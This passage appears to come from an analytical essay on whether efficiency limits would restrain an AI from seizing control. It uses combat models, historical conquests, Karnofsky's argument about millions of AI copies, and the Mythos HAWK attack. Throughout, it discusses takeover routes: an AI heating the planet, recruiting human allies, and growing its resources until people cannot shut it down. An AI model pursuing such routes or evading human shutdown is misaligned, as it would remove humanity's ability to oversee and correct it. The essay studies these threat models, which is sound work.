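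Most warnings about waste heat assume that people would stop increasing energy use before the planet became uncomfortable. Two degrees of warming would harm harvests and coastal cities, and people would have strong reasons to limit energy use well before it reached 60 times the present level. Machines can tolerate much more warming than that. Raising the surroundings from 300 to 310 K lowers the maximum theoretical efficiency of a turbine running at 1,900 K from 84.2 to 83.7 per cent, and it raises the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, by about 3 per cent. An AI that did not care about human welfare would therefore lose very little by heating the planet that much.

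Such an AI would have to consider human comfort while it needed people to run its mines and power stations, or thought they might shut it down. Once robots did all the work and people could no longer interfere, the temperature at which crops fail would not limit how much energy it used.

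## Cases and arguments about how capability turns into control

An AI could ignore people's comfort only after gaining control over them. On the strong reading of the efficiency argument's third premise, the AI could not gain that control without machines far more efficient than today's.

### Parity between rivals

The premise is most convincing in contests between rivals. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a chapter on AI and power, distinguishes "power to", what an actor can do, from "power over" others, which is what matters in a contest. An invention that doubles everyone's output increases everyone's power to make things without giving anyone more power over a rival, because that requires having something the rival doesn't.

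Technologies near their limits rarely provide such an edge. If existing ship engines turn half of their fuel's energy into motion, a better engine can at most double how far a ship goes on the same fuel. The other side's motors, steel and explosives will also be nearly as good as they can be. A defender of the premise can therefore argue that a cleverer side could not field equipment many times better than its opponents'.

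Large gaps in equipment have produced one-sided battles. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Mahdist soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. If both armies had carried weapons close to the physical limit, a difference in equipment could hardly have produced that outcome.

AI may also become more evenly spread. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They expect much of today's AI work to become a commodity that many suppliers can provide. A rival could get the leader's old capabilities cheaply, but its newest systems might still be years behind the leader's. Genewein and colleagues also say that in a conflict only the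 strongest AI may be good enough.

But equally efficient equipment can perform very differently. Suppose unguided bombs typically miss by a kilometre and guided ones by ten metres. The guided bombs fall within an area 10,000 times smaller, so they are up to 10,000 times as likely to hit a small target. Both kinds can contain the same explosive, which may already be as good as chemistry allows. It is therefore reasonable to expect rivals to have equally good engines and explosives, but much less reasonable to expect parity in the sensors, software and plans that direct them.

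### How fast a smaller actor could catch up

An actor can also overtake its opponents with equally good machines if it builds more of them. Suppose it starts with a tenth of its opponents' combined resources and doubles them every year, about the pace estimated earlier for a fully automated economy, while its opponents grow by 3 per cent a year. After t years, its strength relative to theirs is

0.1 × e × (2 / 1.03)^t

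where e is how efficiently it uses resources compared with them. With equal efficiency, it catches up after about 3.5 years. If it is twice as efficient, it needs about 2.4.

A twofold lead, which is more than the best turbines have left to gain, thus saves about one year. The saving is the same from any starting point. An actor that began with a hundredth of its opponents' resources would need 6.9 years at equal efficiency and 5.9 with the twofold lead. Growth rates make a larger difference:

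| Actor's resources | Opponents' resources | Years to catch up, equal efficiency | Years to catch up, twofold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every year | Grow 3% a year | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Double every two years | Grow 3% a year | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Double every year | Grow 50% a year | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Double every year | Double every year | never | never |

The model treats all resources as interchangeable, so a dollar's worth of pizzerias counts as much as a dollar's worth of drones. It also assumes that the actor can keep doubling without running short of transformers, gears or land.

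The most important assumption is that opponents do not react. If they match the actor's growth from the start, the actor never exceeds a tenth of their strength, or a fifth with the twofold lead. If they begin to match it after two years, the actor stays at 38 per cent of their strength and would need machines 2.7 times as efficient as theirs to equal them. Efficiency limits could then decide the outcome, because neither side can outgrow the other. If the opponents wait four years, the actor will already have 1.4 times their resources.

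Besides growing, opponents could seize the actor's factories or cut off its supplies while they are ten times as strong. Whether they would do so would depend on how threatening the actor's growth looked. At market exchange rates, China's economy grew from about an eighth the size of America's in 2000 to three-quarters in 2021, and for most of that time other countries welcomed the trade.

### Numbers and quality in battle

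During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers count for in combat. Suppose one army has A fighters, each of whom disables p enemies an hour, and the other has B fighters, each of whom disables q. In each short interval, the second army loses p × A fighters per hour and the first loses q × B. It follows that pA² and qB² always fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. The army with the larger value wins, which gives

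**fighting strength = quality × number²**

An army of 1,000 soldiers fighting 500 equally effective ones can destroy them and still have about 866 soldiers left (√(1,000² − 500²)). To fight to a draw, the 500 would have to be four times as effective, and an army a tenth the size of its opponent would have to be 100 times as effective.

This supports the parity argument, because nobody can build a tank 100 times better than its rivals by improving its engine and its steel. But it also means an actor can gain more by building more weapons than by building better ones. A factory that makes twice as many identical drones from the same materials quadruples their fighting strength, while making each drone twice as good only doubles it. In the catch-up model, the more efficient factory shortens the wait from 3.5 years to 2.4, and the better drone shortens it to 2.9.

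Lanchester's law applies when every fighter can shoot at any enemy. In a narrow pass or a sword fight, most soldiers have to wait their turn, so strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The law fits the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945 quite well, but analysts who tested it on the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes found a poor fit.

### Millions of AI workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could overpower humanity through their numbers, even if none was smarter than a person. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky uses a forecasting framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the first human-level AI arrives around 2036. Its owner could then use the computers that trained it to run several hundred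 million copies for about a year each. There would be more than 100 times as many copies as people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and they would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, so their number could keep growing.

The starting number of copies depends on the size of the training run and how much computation each copy needs. A training run of 10^30 FLOP uses as much computation as 300 million copies running for a year at 10^14 FLOP per second each. If each copy needed 10^15 FLOP per second, there would be about 30 million. If the training run were also ten times smaller, there would be 3 million, which is still more than the American armed forces. Those 3 million copies would draw about 1.5 gigawatts on Rubin chips, not counting the energy for fetching data. Chips at the limit for conventional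 designs could run about 145 times as many copies on the same electricity, so here efficiency does affect how much power an AI could gain.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems cooperate with each other and want to overthrow humanity. Critics object that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single actor could defeat the rest. He replies that this wouldn't help if the AI systems sided with one another against people. He is right, but if they stayed loyal to rival owners, they would largely offset one another. So his conclusion depends much more on whether AI systems would cooperate than on how many there are.

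The AI systems would also need a safe place to run. A data centre that draws 1.5 gigawatts is hard to hide, and its electricity supplier can disconnect it. Karnofsky answers that AI systems could recruit human allies to own property on their behalf, and that they might become dangerous enough for governments to hesitate before attacking, as many small countries are today. North Korea deters attack with a tiny share of the world's resources. But this protects only the government's control over its own territory, so an AI that wanted to rule the world would have to go much further.

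### The conquistadors

Battles between fixed armies leave out surrender, betrayal and recruitment, which have decided some very unequal contests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that small advantages can be enough, citing the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. Daniel Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, uses the same history to criticise what he calls a simplistic model of military takeovers, in which anyone who wants to take over the world needs more strength than everybody else combined.

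Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, about a thousandth as many as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, could field. By Lanchester's law, each of his men would have had to be a million times as effective as an Aztec warrior to match that force. They had steel, horses and guns, but the Aztecs could still kill them, and they fled the city with heavy losses in 1520. Cortés then allied with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. He attacked the capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. In two years he had gone from a thousandth of his opponents' numbers to rough equality, almost entirely by recruiting allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well.

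Historians point out that these allies did most of the fighting and had their own reasons for it. On this view, the fall of Tenochtitlan was partly a local uprising that the Spanish joined and then took over. This makes the case a weaker example of superior planning, since Cortés's success depended on the empire having many enemies. But a small group still gained control by using other people's soldiers.

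The other main objection is that disease weakened the Aztecs. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, killed people on all sides and wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Historians such as Alfred Crosby treat epidemics as central to the conquest, and an empire that loses its leaders in the middle of a war may collapse against a modest opponent. Evidence from Asia supports Kokotajlo's view better, because disease gave Europeans no comparable help there. Between 1510 and 1515, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the main ports of the Indian Ocean, from opponents who also had guns. However, he gained control of ports and sea routes, not the large states inland.

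At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated some 50,000 Bengali troops with about 3,000 of his own. He had arranged for Mir Jafar, a senior Bengali commander, to change sides, so much of the larger army never fought. The victory brought the company £2.5 million and was a turning point in its rise to power in India. No difference in efficiency between the two sides' cannon explains the result.

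Kokotajlo said in the talk that he had since read several history books and had not changed his mind. But the famous conquests are a sample selected for success. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with equipment much like that of Cortés, and only four survived. They had no rich, centralised empire to capture and no large alliance to join. Some military historians also think the technological gap in the Americas was enormous, which would make the conquests weak evidence about small advantages.

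Yudkowsky and Soares write that small advantages "can compound extremely quickly". The speed depends on how long each round of gains takes. An actor that gains 2 per cent on its rivals per round doubles its relative position after 35 rounds and improves it tenfold after 116. The tenfold improvement takes more than a century if each round consists of building a steelworks and lasts a year, but a little over two years if each round consists of improving a program and lasts a week.

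### A broken signature scheme and a stolen fortune

Two events in 2026 involved very large gains in fields where energy efficiency does not usefully limit progress. The first involved HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of checking who sent a message). Its designers had proposed it as an American standard that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

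For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. No engine or conventional chip could be improved by nearly that much. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack, though. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but make HAWK much less attractive to use.

The discovery gave nobody power over anyone, because no product used HAWK and Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. After confirming the result, the designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the announcement (The Hacker News, 2026). A hostile actor that found such a flaw in a widely used scheme and kept it secret could have gained a great deal.

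The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher remains safe. The work took the model about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. An AI with no reason to wait for them could have moved on sooner, at the risk of acting on a mistake.

The second event was a theft by human hackers, who took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on about 29 October. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that American investigators blame a North Korean group. AI played only a minor part. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says that the attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools at one stage and that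 nothing else they did required AI.

The $6 billion Binance theft was worth about a fifth of North Korea's annual output, which South Korean estimates put at around $30 billion. The country's power stations and factories are badly outdated, and upgrading them all to the best modern standard would have taken decades. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that American agencies consider stolen cryptocurrency a major source of money for its weapons programmes. The theft is therefore a real case of a country with a weak economy gaining resources for military use by capturing them instead of producing them.

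Greig reports that investigators and companies froze about $3 billion of the stolen money within days and that Binance replaced the stolen coins from its reserves. The thieves usually hand what they steal to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so North Korea will receive less than the remaining $3.3 billion. The theft also did not give North Korea control of Binance, which reopened after a few days.

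### Intelligence, access and other bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a very intelligent AI would automatically be powerful. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat power as the ability to change one's surroundings and attribute the growth of human power to technology, since human brains have hardly changed. On this view, an AI's power depends on the tools, money and authority people give it. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", expect people and organisations to stay in control, and think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

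They also distinguish inventing AI methods from developing applications and adopting them, and they expect adoption to be slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to reorganize their buildings and work to suit them. The motors were already efficient for much of that time. If an AI depended on existing firms, this kind of delay would restrain it much more than any limit on motor efficiency would.

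*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concedes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, and that one can dispute whether intelligence best explains humanity's control over other species. But AI systems could also form groups and use and invent technology. People may also willingly grant AI systems access. A company that lets an AI manage its purchasing because this is profitable has given it some control, regardless of how efficient the company's machines are.

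Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, makes a case against runaway AI that does not depend on efficiency limits. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back, and they would have to advance the whole economy. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who points out that Intel has long used its own chips to design faster ones, a feedback loop that made the company large without causing runaway growth. World economic growth slowed from over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s, even as computers took over more work.

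These bottlenecks, like the turbine backlogs, would slow an AI that depended on human workers much more than they would slow a fully automated economy. Faster chips helped Intel's engineers but did not create more engineers, whereas AI workers can copy themselves. A cap on how fast the world economy grows also does not limit how much of it one actor can control. Clive's company, for example, took over the revenues of Bengal without first making Bengal richer.

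Vinding also uses chess to argue that human abilities are closer to the maximum than people assume. On the standard rating scale, a beginner is at about 300, the best human rating ever is 2882, and estimates for a perfect player are around 3600. By this measure, the best human has covered most of the distance from beginner to perfect play. But a player rated 700 points below their opponent would score less than 2 per cent of the available points. The champion would therefore lose almost every game to a perfect player, which suggests that a small remaining gap in ability can still decide a contest.

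However, chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who began a slow game with an extra queen should usually beat any program. In a contest with humanity, an AI would start without an army and, by most measures, with far fewer resources, so greater skill might not be enough to win.

### Limits that restrain control more than efficiency does

Genewein and colleagues sort the fundamental limits on a superintelligence into six kinds. The ratings in the last column below are rough and are not theirs.

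| Kind of limit | Example | Restraint on gaining control |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals cannot exceed the speed of light | Weak, except against strong encryption |
| Real time | Some experiments cannot be simulated | Strong |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Strong |
| Knowledge | Measurements are never perfectly precise | Moderate |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps to solve | Strong against encryption, otherwise weak |
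| Logic | No program can settle every mathematical question | Very weak |

Experiments would slow a superintelligence because physical processes take time however fast it thinks. Suppose a new weapon takes five years to develop, four for design and one for tests. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would finish the design in about three and a half hours, but the tests would still take a year, so the whole project would be only about five times as fast. If tests had taken half of the original time, it would be only twice as fast. Running many tests at once and using better simulations would help, but neither can speed up corrosion that takes months. Claude broke HAWK in 60 hours partly because it could test every idea on a computer.

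Construction imposes a similar delay. An AI that designed a perfect factory in an afternoon would still have to get it built, at first by persuading or paying people to do the work. These delays would probably matter more than the last few per cent of motor efficiency, because they determine how long opponents have to react.

Greater intelligence can only slowly extend how far ahead events can be predicted. In a weather forecast, small errors double about every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise allow for ten more doublings, so they extend a useful forecast by at most 20 days. It may be even harder to plan around what millions of people will do, because people change their behaviour when they notice someone is predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their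 own interests.

Even so, a modest lead in prediction can be valuable if rivals face the same limit. In June 1944, neither side could forecast the weather a month ahead, but Allied meteorologists foresaw a short break in the storms over the English Channel. German forecasters, who had fewer reports from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to continue. The Allies landed in Normandy during the break, when several German commanders were away from their posts.

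Problems that take too many steps to solve exactly are less of an obstacle than they first appear. If the work doubles with each added item, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. But Genewein and colleagues note that such results often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions tend to work well in practice. For example, a general can supply an army using good routes, even if they aren't the best possible ones.

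Encryption is an exception, because its designers choose problems with no useful approximate answer. An attacker who tried every 256-bit key would have to test about 10^77 of them. Even if each test erased just one bit at the Landauer limit, the search would use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years. This energy limit protects weaker parties from a more capable opponent, but only against a search through every key. A reversible computer would escape the energy limit, though it would still need as many steps. An attacker who found a mathematical shortcut like the one in HAWK would avoid most of those steps, and one who could bribe the key's owner would not need to search.

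Resistance from other people is the most variable restraint, and it is missing from the list because it isn't a limit on intelligence. People can refuse to cooperate, form alliances and shut things down, but only if they notice in time and have the means to act. After the Binance theft, firms that could block transactions froze nearly half of the money. Several other platforms said their systems were decentralised and they had no way to stop anyone from using them.
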